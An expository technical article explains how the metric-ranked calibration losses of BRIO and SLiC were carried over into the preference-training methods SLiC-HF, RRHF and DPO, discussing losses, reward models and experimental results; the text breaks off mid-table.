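# From metric-ranked calibration losses to SLiC-HF, RRHF and DPO: what was inherited and what changed

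## Background: scoring whole outputs and learning from comparisons

Large language models are usually trained on comparisons at a late stage. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones. Until 2023 the standard method was reinforcement learning. That spring three research groups proposed simpler methods: RRHF, SLiC-HF and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Each applies a loss, a number that training reduces, directly to the probabilities the model gives to the competing answers.

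Losses of much the same shape already existed. In 2022 two methods, BRIO and SLiC, had trained summarizers and other text generators to give higher probability to outputs that an automatic metric scored higher, so nobody had to compare outputs by hand.

### The probability of a whole output

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the input and on the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a definition that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, share with nearly everyone since. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

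log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here π is the model, x the input and y an output of n tokens. The sum is the output's *sequence likelihood*, and all five methods compute their scores from it.

Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so the sum tends to fall as the output gets longer. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each give a total of −6.9, and twenty give −13.9, even though the probability at each step is the same. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) showed in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that this effect can be severe. They searched exhaustively for the most probable translation of every sentence in a standard English–German test set, and the empty translation was the most probable for more than half of the sentences.

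### Why one target text leaves the order open

Ordinary training pairs each input with one human-written output, the *target text*, and raises that text's sequence likelihood. The loss depends only on this likelihood. Suppose two models both give the target summary of an article a probability of one in a thousand. The first model gives a good paraphrase a probability of one in ten thousand and a summary with an invented fact one in a hundred thousand, while the second model reverses those two figures. Both models have the same loss on this example, so training does not favour the first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *BRIO* that a model with zero loss would give all its probability to the target text, so the paraphrase and the summary with the invented fact would both have probability zero.

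Models still learn some ordering of outputs by generalizing across inputs. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (the SLiC paper), note that if each input had many target texts, the model could learn from their relative frequencies. Most datasets have only one target per input, so the model has to rely on generalization. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, add that this kind of training does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor human texts along with good ones. Another problem is exposure bias, a mismatch that arises because the model continues human-written text in training but its own text, including its mistakes, in use.

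Liu and colleagues tested how well BART, a pretrained summarizer, ranks its own summaries of news articles. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with the target text. For each article, they checked whether BART assigned a higher probability to the best-scoring summary than to the worst. The average ROUGE-1 scores were far apart, at 54.0 for the best summaries and 33.5 for the worst, yet BART assigned the better summary a higher probability in only 54.80% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. After BRIO training, the figure was 79.63%.

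Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ran a similar test on newer models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, using human judgements instead of ROUGE. Before preference training, models ranked the pairs poorly on all but one of the common datasets. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the better answers alone, the ranking hardly improved. They did not find this surprising, since such training gives the model no information about how the better answer compares with the worse one.

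### Candidates and how models produce them

To learn an order, a model needs several outputs for the same input, called *candidates*. Nobody can list every possible output, so all the methods work with a handful, usually written by a model. Candidates are *on-policy* if they come from the model being trained and *off-policy* if they come from other models or from people.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, say four. At each step it extends all four with possible next tokens and keeps the four most probable results. The final outputs are probable but often nearly identical. Diverse beam search, which Liu and colleagues used for BRIO, splits the beams into groups and forces the groups to differ. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. This gives variety while excluding the very unlikely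 tokens that ruin a text.

The ordering problem also appears in beam search. When Liu and colleagues widened BART's beam from 4 to 100, ROUGE-1 fell from 44.29 to 42.79, even though a wider beam considers more candidates and should find better ones. They attribute the drop to the wider search bringing in poor candidates that the model cannot tell from good ones.

### Metric labels and preference labels

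One source of the correct order is a *metric label*, which ranks candidates by an automatic score such as ROUGE. Metric labels are easy to produce for any dataset that has target texts. But the score measures resemblance to the target, so it cannot identify an output that is better than the target, as Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF*. Such outputs are common. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of the largest feedback-trained model to the original human ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

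ROUGE is also a weak guide to quality below that ceiling. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and found them of little use for identifying the summaries people liked. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from ordinarily trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the better model they had trained on human feedback.

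A *preference label* is a judgement that one output is better than another, made by a person or by a model trained on such judgements. The better output is the *preferred response*, y+, and the worse is the *rejected response*, y−. Ziegler and colleagues first tried asking people for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent ones. In synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

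Comparisons are still noisy. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, yet labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At those rates, a second careful reader would reverse about one label in four.

### The reward model and the RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels for training in two steps. The first step trains a *reward model*, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a whole response. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers y+ to y− with probability σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)). The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability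 of the choices people actually made. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and DPO later relies on this.

Labelers can also rank longer lists. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the usual practice of ranking four to nine candidates per prompt and splitting the ranking into pairs, which gives six pairs for four candidates and 36 for nine.

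In the second step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually one named PPO, makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score includes a penalty. For each response the model collects

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

and training maximizes the average of R over the model's own responses. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training. The bracket is the *log-ratio*, which measures how much more likely training has made this response. A response that has become ten times as likely has a log-ratio of 2.3 and loses 2.3β of its reward. Averaged over the model's responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Hence the short description of RLHF as reward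 minus a KL penalty.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training against one reward model with penalties of varying strength. Under light optimization, people liked the summaries better. Under heavier optimization, the summaries got worse but the predicted preference did not fall, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also mention, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that the penalty keeps the model being trained from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

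This procedure requires a lot of computation. PPO needs four models at once, as Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) note in *RRHF*: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the expected reward. The model being trained must also generate new responses throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning step on a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Each of the 2023 papers cites the procedure's complexity as the reason for using a plain loss.

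### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The C in SLiC stands for calibration. In the word's older, statistical sense, a model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

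In the SLiC paper, Zhao and colleagues call sequence likelihood calibrated when it ranks candidates by quality, so that the better candidate has the higher probability, by any margin. A *calibration loss* trains the model to rank candidates this way. Liu and colleagues call the same property "coordinated" and keep "calibration" for the statistical sense, which makes the two 2022 papers easy to misread when read together.

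Correct ranking and calibration do not imply each other. Squaring the probability of every output and rescaling so that the total is one again preserves the order, but the probabilities no longer match the frequencies they matched before. Conversely, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers every four-option question with 25% on each option. If the right answers are spread evenly across the options, the model's calibration error is zero, but it cannot rank any answer above another.

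Ranking and calibration can improve together. BRIO training cut BART's expected calibration error on individual tokens from 0.41 to 0.27 on the news articles. Preference training has a poorer record on calibration. If 70% of people prefer y+ to y−, a model that splits its probability between them 51 to 49 or 99 to 1 has the order right, but only a 70 to 30 split matches the human frequencies. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO push models towards lopsided splits, and that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where they measured calibration errors between 14.22% and 20.10%.

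Chen and colleagues found that most of the preference-trained models they tested gave the better answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. This is partly because preferred answers tend to be longer and so have lower sequence likelihood. But on one dataset, Zephyr 7B, a DPO-trained model, ranked the preferred answer higher in only 42% of pairs by raw sequence likelihood, and still only 54% after division by length.

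### Five papers in fourteen months

BRIO (Liu et al.) was released in March 2022, SLiC (Zhao et al.) in September 2022, and RRHF (Yuan et al.) in April 2023. SLiC-HF (Zhao et al.) and DPO (Rafailov et al.) both followed in May 2023.

Some of the links between these losses are documented. Yuan and colleagues credit BRIO for their ranking loss, and SLiC-HF, by largely the same team as SLiC, is SLiC with human preferences as the source of the order. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective instead, and arrived at a loss that also compares the sequence likelihoods of two responses. All five groups had to decide where the label comes from, what assumption links scores to preferences, what role a reference model plays, how to treat length and the gap between scores, whether to keep some ordinary training on good outputs, and which candidates to compare. The question is which of these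 parts the losses of 2023 inherited from those of 2022, which were new, and which were lost.

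## The metric-ranked losses of BRIO and SLiC

BRIO and SLiC both aim to make a model's most probable output also the best output it could produce. Ordinary training does not achieve this, so users correct the search with decoding heuristics. They tune the beam width on held-out data, divide each sequence likelihood by a power of the length to avoid favoring short outputs, and prevent the model from repeating any three-word sequence. If sequence likelihood ranked outputs by quality, a plain search for the most probable output would be enough, and a more thorough search would give better text.

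### Earlier ranking losses in machine translation

Training on ordered candidates predates BRIO and SLiC. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, worked on translation systems that scored each candidate with a weighted sum of features, such as phrase lengths. MERT, the standard method for setting the weights, optimized only the quality of the top-scoring candidate. Hopkins and May wanted the whole order to be right. For each sentence, they drew 5,000 random pairs of candidates and scored the candidates with BLEU+1, a sentence-level version of BLEU, the usual word-overlap metric for translation. They discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.05, kept the 50 pairs with the largest differences, and trained a standard classifier to tell the better candidate from the worse. With 15 or 19 features, their method produced translations about as good as MERT's. It still worked with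 hundreds or thousands of features, while MERT broke down.

*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) brought losses of this family to neural translation models, where training adjusts the whole network and not just a short list of weights. It compared five sequence-level losses, each combined with ordinary next-token training, using 16 candidates per sentence generated by the model. On German–English translation, next-token training alone scored 32.23 BLEU and the five combinations scored between 32.55 and 32.84, so the choice of loss mattered little.

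Edunov and colleagues also found that training could become unstable when they added the human translation to the candidates. The model gave low probability to nearly everything, including its own outputs, and gave the human translation only a slightly higher probability. A loss that depends only on the differences between scores allows this, because those differences don't change when every score falls by the same amount. BRIO and SLiC rank only model-written candidates. They use the target text to measure the candidates and, in most versions, for ordinary training alongside the ranking.

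### BRIO's loss over all pairs

One of the five losses Edunov and colleagues tested is a hinge loss that compares each candidate with the best one. Liu and colleagues object that a model can bring such a loss to zero by scoring the best candidate far above the rest, however it orders the others. BRIO therefore compares every pair of candidates.

The procedure starts from a summarizer that has already had ordinary training, either BART or a similar model named PEGASUS. The summarizer writes 16 candidates for each article by diverse beam search, and ROUGE overlap with the target text puts them in order from y₁, the best, to y₁₆, the worst. The ranking loss is

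L_rank = Σ over all i < j of max(0, f(yⱼ) − f(yᵢ) + (j − i)δ)

Here f is the sequence likelihood divided by a power of the length, and δ is the margin. Sixteen candidates give 120 pairs. A candidate's f has to exceed that of the next-ranked candidate by at least δ, and the best candidate's f has to exceed the worst's by at least 15δ.

Suppose three candidates, listed from best to worst by ROUGE, have model scores of −1.2, −1.1 and −1.6, and δ is 0.1. The best candidate should lead the middle one by 0.1 but trails it by 0.1, so this pair adds 0.2 to the loss. The other two pairs add nothing because the best candidate leads the worst by 0.4, more than the required 0.2, and the middle one leads the worst by 0.5, more than the required 0.1. Training on this example therefore raises the best candidate's score and lowers the middle one's, but does not push the worst one's in either direction.

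BRIO uses ROUGE only to rank the candidates, so two neighbours in the ranking get the same margin whether their ROUGE scores differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points. Liu and colleagues similarly describe an ideal model that gives the target text a fixed share of the probability and divides the remainder among the other candidates, with better candidates getting more. They don't specify how much more, so BRIO has no counterpart to the Bradley-Terry model. BRIO's score also doesn't include a reference model.

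BRIO's full loss adds the ranking loss, with a weight of 100, to a cross-entropy term on the target text. A model trained on the ranking loss alone can still evaluate summaries but can no longer generate them.

### BRIO's results

Liu and colleagues tested BRIO on three sets of news articles. On CNN/DailyMail, where the target texts are the bullet-point highlights of each article, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 47.78. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with very short summaries, it rose from 47.46 to 49.07, and on New York Times articles from 55.78 to 57.75. Training took little compute, with one pass through the data taking about 20 hours on four consumer graphics cards. On CNN/DailyMail, the model peaked before the end of the first pass.

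The version with the ranking loss alone partly shows how much of this gain comes from choosing better summaries and how much from writing better ones, since it can only pick from candidates that the original summarizer wrote. On CNN/DailyMail it reached 47.28, which accounts for most of the improvement. On the New York Times articles it reached only 55.98, a gain of 0.20 out of the full version's 1.97. BART could evidently already write better summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than the ones it selected, but that does not explain the gain on every dataset.

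The ranking test on which BART scored 54.80% and BRIO 79.63% compared only the best and worst candidates for each article, which are the easiest pair to tell apart. Liu and colleagues also measured the order of all 16 candidates with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On candidates from PEGASUS, the correlation between sequence likelihood and ROUGE-1 was 0.12 for BART and 0.28 for BRIO. On each model's own candidates, it was 0.05 for BART and 0.18 for BRIO. BRIO orders candidates considerably better than BART, but its likelihoods are still a poor guide to which of two middling summaries is better.

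Even this partial order changed how the model responds to a wider search. BART's ROUGE-1 falls as the beam widens, while BRIO's rises at every step:

| Beam width | BART | BRIO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

BRIO gains less than half a point from a beam 25 times as wide, which is too little to justify the extra computation in practice. But it matters that the score rises, because this shows that the extra candidates no longer mislead the model. With the wider beam, BRIO's lead over BART grows from 3.49 points to 5.44.

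Liu and colleagues used ROUGE both to rank candidate summaries for training and to evaluate the results, so BRIO might merely have learned to score well on ROUGE. They checked this with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them. Training on the ROUGE order raised BERTScore from 27.38 to 32.11. Training on the BERTScore order raised ROUGE-1 to 47.53, almost as high as training on the ROUGE order did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come from exploiting the weaknesses of one metric. However, both metrics measure closeness to the target text, so neither would reveal a summary that copies the target's faults.

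One of those faults shows what a ranking loss adds. Of the 11,490 target texts in the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 contain the words "click here", left over from a hyperlink. BART wrote the phrase in 96 summaries, and BRIO wrote it in none. Liu and colleagues think candidates with the phrase seldom scored well on ROUGE, so training lowered their probability. Cross-entropy training has no such mechanism, because it never shows the model an output to avoid.

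BRIO also copied less from the article than BART. In its summaries, 23.8% of the two-word sequences did not occur in the article, against 9.2% for BART and 48.7% for the human-written targets. Training on only 100 articles was enough to raise ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.29 to 45.81.

### SLiC's third stage

SLiC adds calibration as a third stage after pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on target texts for one task. The fine-tuned model generates a set of candidates for each training input, 15 in the main experiments, and each candidate is scored by its similarity to the target text. Training then continues on a calibration loss plus a regularization term, either cross-entropy or a KL penalty, that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned state. Because the model generates all the candidates before calibration begins, SLiC avoids the constant generation that makes reinforcement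 learning slow.

For the similarity score, Zhao and colleagues used the model itself. As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which depends on the surrounding text and on the input. The score compares these hidden states in three steps:

1. For each span of n tokens in the candidate, find the most similar span in the target text. The average of these similarities is the precision, Pₙ. It is high if everything in the candidate has a match in the target.
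2. Do the same in the other direction. The average is the recall, Rₙ, which is high if the candidate covers everything in the target.
3. Combine the two into 2PₙRₙ / (Pₙ + Rₙ), and add up the results for spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. The total is the score s(y).

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for preferring this measure to ROUGE. It adds almost no computation, since it needs no second model. It takes the input into account, whereas ROUGE compares only the two texts. It also differs from the metric used to evaluate the final result, so the model has less opportunity to exploit that metric.

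They compared the two orderings on four summarization datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, RedditTIFU (informal stories) and SAMSum (chat dialogues). They measured quality with a combination of three ROUGE variants, averaged over the datasets. Ordering the candidates by ROUGE improved this measure by 3.26% over the fine-tuned model, and ordering them by hidden states improved it by 3.20%. A cruder ordering, based on fixed representations of single tokens without their context, improved it by 1.64%, about half as much. Together with BRIO's BERTScore result, this shows that the loss works with any reasonable ranking.

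### Four losses and one comparison

Zhao and colleagues tested four calibration losses to learn whether it matters how much higher one candidate scores than another, and whether it helps to compare a whole list at once instead of a pair. In the formulas, y+ is the candidate with the higher similarity score, y− is the one with the lower score, and δ is the margin, which the SLiC paper writes as β.

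**Rank loss:** max(0, δ − log π(y+|x) + log π(y−|x))

**Margin loss:** max(0, δ[s(y+) − s(y−)] − log π(y+|x) + log π(y−|x))

**List-wise loss:** Σ over all i < j of max(0, δ(j − i) − log π(yᵢ|x) + log π(yⱼ|x))

**Expected reward loss:** −Σᵢ s(yᵢ) · π(yᵢ|x) / Σⱼ π(yⱼ|x)

The rank loss takes a random pair of candidates and is zero once the better one's log-likelihood exceeds the other's by a fixed margin, δ. Suppose the better candidate has a sequence log-likelihood of −40, the worse has −38, and δ is 10, the value in the final SLiC models. The loss is 10 + 40 − 38 = 12. Training raises the first log-likelihood and lowers the second until the better candidate leads by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the other.

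The margin loss scales the required gap by the difference in similarity, so two candidates of nearly equal quality need little separation. If they score 3.2 and 3.0, the required gap with the same δ is only 10 × 0.2 = 2, and the loss is 4.

The list-wise loss is BRIO's without the division by length. The expected reward loss has no margin. It rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to one and maximizes the average similarity score, weighted by those probabilities. Edunov and colleagues had used the same loss, which they called risk, and got their best result with it.

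Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each loss, and the margin where there was one. All four losses improved on the fine-tuned model:

| Loss | Compares | Uses | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Pairs | Order only | 4.27% |
| Margin | Pairs | Amount of difference | 3.63% |
| List-wise | Whole list | Order only | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | Whole list | Amount of difference | 3.47% |

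Zhao and colleagues take the rank loss's first place to mean that the relative order of the candidates matters more than the absolute values of their similarity. The table supports this only in part. Of the two pairwise losses, the one that uses only order does better by 0.64 percentage points, but the two losses on lists differ by a negligible 0.02 points. The list-wise loss also uses only order, and it scored below the margin loss. One could equally conclude that pairs are better than lists, since both pairwise losses beat both losses on lists.

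The differences are small. The fine-tuned model's combined score is about 32, so the spread between first and last place is around a quarter of a ROUGE point. The winner also varies by dataset. The rank loss had the highest ROUGE-1 on three of the four datasets but the lowest on the Reddit stories, 30.34 against 30.99 for expected reward. For the methods of 2023, the ablation's more useful result is that a loss can compare only two candidates at a time, and ignore how much better one is than the other, with no measurable drop in quality.

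### Whether the most probable output became the best

In one of the experiments behind SLiC's claim to make decoding heuristics unnecessary, Zhao and colleagues varied the beam width from 1 to 20. On the Reddit stories, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 fell from 27.78 with one beam to 24.10 with 20, while the calibrated model scored 30.00 and 30.02. On CNN/DailyMail, the fine-tuned model fell from 45.11 to 44.33, while the calibrated one rose from 45.72 to 46.90. The calibrated model's Reddit score peaks at 30.31 with ten beams and then dips, so Zhao and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the improvement with more candidates monotonic, but the steep decline is gone. The calibrated models in this experiment used the expected reward loss, so avoiding that decline does not require a hinge loss.

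Calibration also made the other two heuristics mostly unnecessary. Turning off length normalization lowered the fine-tuned models' performance by 5.15% and the calibrated models' by about a tenth of a percentage point. The fine-tuned model repeated a word or phrase twice in a row in 0.90% of its Reddit summaries. The calibrated model, without length normalization, did so in 0.03%, compared with 0.09% of the human-written summaries.

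Zhao and colleagues also calibrated models of four sizes, from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, and saw no obvious sign that the benefit fades with scale, but the trend differed between datasets. With five beams, the gain in ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail shrank from 2.20 points for the smallest model to 1.68 for the largest, while on the chat dialogues it grew from 1.01 to 1.48. On CNN/DailyMail, a calibrated model with 200 million parameters scored 46.18, while an uncalibrated model ten times as large scored 45.40.

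The final models, which had 2 billion parameters and used the rank loss, improved on their fine-tuned versions in all eight tasks that Zhao and colleagues tried, including writing questions about a passage and turning structured data into sentences. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail and from 28.73 to 32.03 on the Reddit stories, but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum. The CNN/DailyMail score is slightly above the 47.78 that BRIO reached with a model about a fifth of the size, although BRIO, unlike SLiC, was trained on the same metric used to evaluate it.

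All of these results measure closeness to a target text, so they show only that the most probable output came to resemble what a person had written. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that SLiC depends on high-quality target texts, which are not always available.

### Why the rank loss suited human comparisons

A person who marks the better of two summaries provides all the information the rank loss needs. The margin and expected reward losses instead require a number for every candidate, and people had struggled to give consistent numbers when Ziegler and colleagues asked for them. The list-wise loss requires a complete ranking, which for 15 candidates means ordering 105 pairs.

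The similarity score, too, affects the rank loss only in that it determines which candidate is y+ and which is y−. Any other way of ranking the two candidates can replace it, including one that doesn't use a target text. Zhao and colleagues make this point in the SLiC-HF paper, where they keep the rank loss partly for its "natural fit to pairwise human feedback data".

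## Preference labels in place of metrics: SLiC-HF and RRHF

In 2022, Zhao and colleagues listed as one of SLiC's contributions that its similarity score came from the model itself, so it needed neither an outside metric nor human feedback. Eight months later, SLiC-HF, by largely the same team, kept the rank loss but replaced that score with human feedback. RRHF had made a similar change to BRIO's loss a month earlier.

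### What similarity to a target text leaves out

ROUGE cannot identify a candidate that is better than the target text, because it penalizes any departure from the target, even one that corrects an error. If the target omits an article's main point, a candidate that includes that point will usually score lower than an otherwise identical candidate that omits it.

*BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) measured the faithfulness of BRIO's summaries with QAFactEval, which generates questions about a summary and checks the answers against the article. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's summaries scored 4.551, BRIO's 4.070 and the human-written targets 3.460. The order was the same on XSum. The CNN/DailyMail targets often contain information the article lacks. BRIO learned to resemble them, and its summaries became less faithful. On a second measure, in which a language model grades consistency, BRIO scored slightly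 higher than BART, at 4.45 against 4.42.

Lee and colleagues kept BRIO's loss and changed only the label, ranking each candidate by its average ROUGE overlap with the others. They reasoned that an invented fact would appear in only a few candidates. QAFactEval rose to 4.392, recovering about two thirds of what BRIO had lost, while ROUGE-1 fell from 47.74 to 45.81. The same loss can make summaries more or less faithful, depending on how the candidates are ranked.

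A person comparing two summaries judges them against the original text rather than the target summary, so human comparisons can reward a summary for being better than the target.

### SLiC-HF: the old loss with a new judge

SLiC-HF summarizes Reddit posts. Its labels are about 64,000 human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected and published three years earlier. The full loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y+|x) + log π(y−|x)) − λ log π(y\*|x)

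The first term is SLiC's rank loss with a margin δ of 1. The second is a cross-entropy loss with weight λ, where y\* is either the target text or the best-ranked candidate. The only new element is the method for choosing which response is y+ and which is y−.

The published human comparisons covered summaries written by other models. Zhao and colleagues tried using those pairs directly in the loss, but in their main version the model being trained writes its own candidate summaries, and a second model, trained on the human comparisons, ranks them. They built two versions of this second model from T5-XXL, a text-to-text model with 11 billion parameters.

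The *reward model* takes a post and one summary as input. It is trained to output "Good" for summaries that people preferred and "Bad" for those they rejected, and the probability it assigns to "Good" is the summary's score. The *ranking model* takes a post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". It ranks a list with a knockout tournament, which for eight candidates takes seven comparisons and yields seven pairs for the loss.

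On held-out human comparisons, the reward model picked the preferred summary 71.34% of the time and the ranking model 73.23%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from converting comparisons into single scores. This noise can arise because the training labels mark a mediocre summary as "Good" if its rival was worse and a decent one as "Bad" if its rival was excellent. SLiC-HF can avoid this conversion because a rank loss doesn't need single scores, whereas PPO needs one for every response. Neither model had much room to improve, because the researchers who designed the original labeling task agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

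Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter summarizer on the ranking model's rankings. The ranking model ranked the summarizer's output above the target texts in 44.96% of cases before this training and 85.51% after it, while ROUGE-1 fell from 35.10 to 34.69. Judging by ROUGE, as the BRIO and SLiC papers did, one would have concluded that the training did slight harm.

The 85.51% is a generous estimate because the judge that produced it was also used to choose the training pairs. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked human raters to judge four summaries for each of 100 posts, with three raters per post. The four were the target text and the outputs of the fine-tuned model, the same model after more fine-tuning on the best of its own candidates, and SLiC-HF.

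| Summary | Chosen as best | Average quality (1–5) | Rated factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target text | 13% | 3.17 | 94.16% |
| Fine-tuned model | 5% | 3.10 | 94.85% |
| Further fine-tuned model | 5% | 3.32 | 94.85% |
| SLiC-HF | 73% | 3.82 | 96.56% |

In the remaining 4% of cases, the raters had no preference. SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer, averaging about 38 words, compared with 27 for the targets and 24 for the fine-tuned model. A longer summary can cover more of the post, but SLiC-HF still received higher ratings when Zhao and colleagues grouped the summaries by length.

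### SLiC-HF against reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues considered PPO too hard to reimplement and tune correctly, so they compared SLiC-HF with published summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter PPO model. Raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34% when the ranking model had supplied the labels, and by 56% to 44% when the reward model had, but the second difference is not statistically significant.

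SLiC-HF's summarizer was an eighth the size of PPO's, but its labels came from a model with 11 billion parameters, while PPO's reward model had 6 billion. Before any preference training, raters had already preferred Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned model to its counterpart by the same 56% to 44%, again without statistical significance, so the version trained on the reward model's labels ended with the same lead it had started with. SLiC-HF's summaries were also a little longer than PPO's, at 37 to 38 words against 33, and at equal length the win rates were similar.

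The comparison does support the claim that SLiC-HF matches PPO while using much less computing resources. It keeps one model in memory during training, while PPO keeps four. Like SLiC, it generates all its candidates before training, so generation and ranking can run in parallel.

### RRHF: ranking k responses by reward

RRHF applies the same idea to chat assistants. For each prompt it takes k responses, which can come from the model being trained, from other models or from people. A reward function gives each response yᵢ a score rᵢ. The model being trained gives it a score pᵢ, which is its sequence likelihood divided by its number of tokens. The loss is

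Σ over all pairs with rᵢ < rⱼ of max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ) − log π(y_best|x)

where y_best is the response with the highest reward. A pair adds to the first term only if the model gives the worse response the higher score. The three candidates in the earlier BRIO example, with model scores of −1.2, −1.1 and −1.6 from best to worst, have a ranking loss of 0.1 here, compared with 0.2 under BRIO, because RRHF has no margin.

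Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF's ranking loss as "inspired by" BRIO and cite SLiC alongside it as an earlier use of ranking losses in summarization. They explain that they left out the margin because the results were good without it and tuning it took time.

RRHF defines the reward function as either a human or a neural network, and its main experiments use a network. The prompts come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which each conversation ends with one reply that people preferred and one that they rejected. RRHF typically adds four model-generated responses to these two, which makes six candidates and 15 pairs, and scores all six with a public reward model. That reward model was trained on the same dataset but matched the human choice on only 68.49% of the test pairs, so its ranking can override the human preference recorded in the data.

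The RRHF experiments started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. RRHF raised its average reward from −1.18 to −1.03, the same score PPO reached. In 100 human comparisons with PPO, RRHF won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. Against the preferred replies in the dataset, it won 59, tied 30 and lost 11.

RRHF's 27 to 25 result against PPO is a draw, though Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperforms PPO. The difference would be too small to separate the two methods even if the annotators were very consistent, and on the pairs that several annotators judged, any two agreed only 57.7% of the time. As with SLiC-HF, the practical gain is that a much simpler procedure did as well.

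Yuan and colleagues tested the ranking term by removing it, which left ordinary training on the highest-reward response. The average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Alpaca started at −1.18, so training on the best response alone accounts for 0.04 of the 0.15 improvement and the ranking term for the other 0.11. Three repeated runs of a similar set-up differed by at most 0.04, so the ranking term's effect is probably real, although the training labels and the evaluation scores came from the same reward model.

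RRHF also teaches the model to assign higher likelihoods to better responses, as BRIO and SLiC were designed to do and PPO does not. Yuan and colleagues measured how often each model gave the human-preferred reply in the dataset a higher length-normalized likelihood than the rejected one. Alpaca did so 45.13% of the time, compared with 46.03% after PPO and 61.75% after RRHF. PPO improved the responses the model writes but barely changed how it ranks other responses.

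### Were preference labels new?

The papers give several reasons to doubt that the step from 2022 to 2023 was a move from metrics to human preferences.

BRIO did not require ROUGE. Liu and colleagues write in the BRIO paper that the quality measure "can be defined in many ways" and that the method could optimize any target metric. BRIO's first author replaced ROUGE in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same month as SLiC-HF and DPO. The paper kept the BRIO loss but used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to rank BART's candidates. In 50 comparisons by experts, the summarizer trained on GPT-4's rankings won or tied 39 times, and a summarizer trained only to imitate GPT-4's own summaries won or tied 17 times. The paper lists RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO as the latest work in the same line of methods as BRIO.

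Preference labels were not new either. RLHF had used them on language models since at least 2019, and SLiC-HF reused an RLHF dataset.

Human judgements also seldom reached the losses of 2023 directly. In most of the experiments, a model decided which response was better:

| Experiment | What decided the order |
|---|---|
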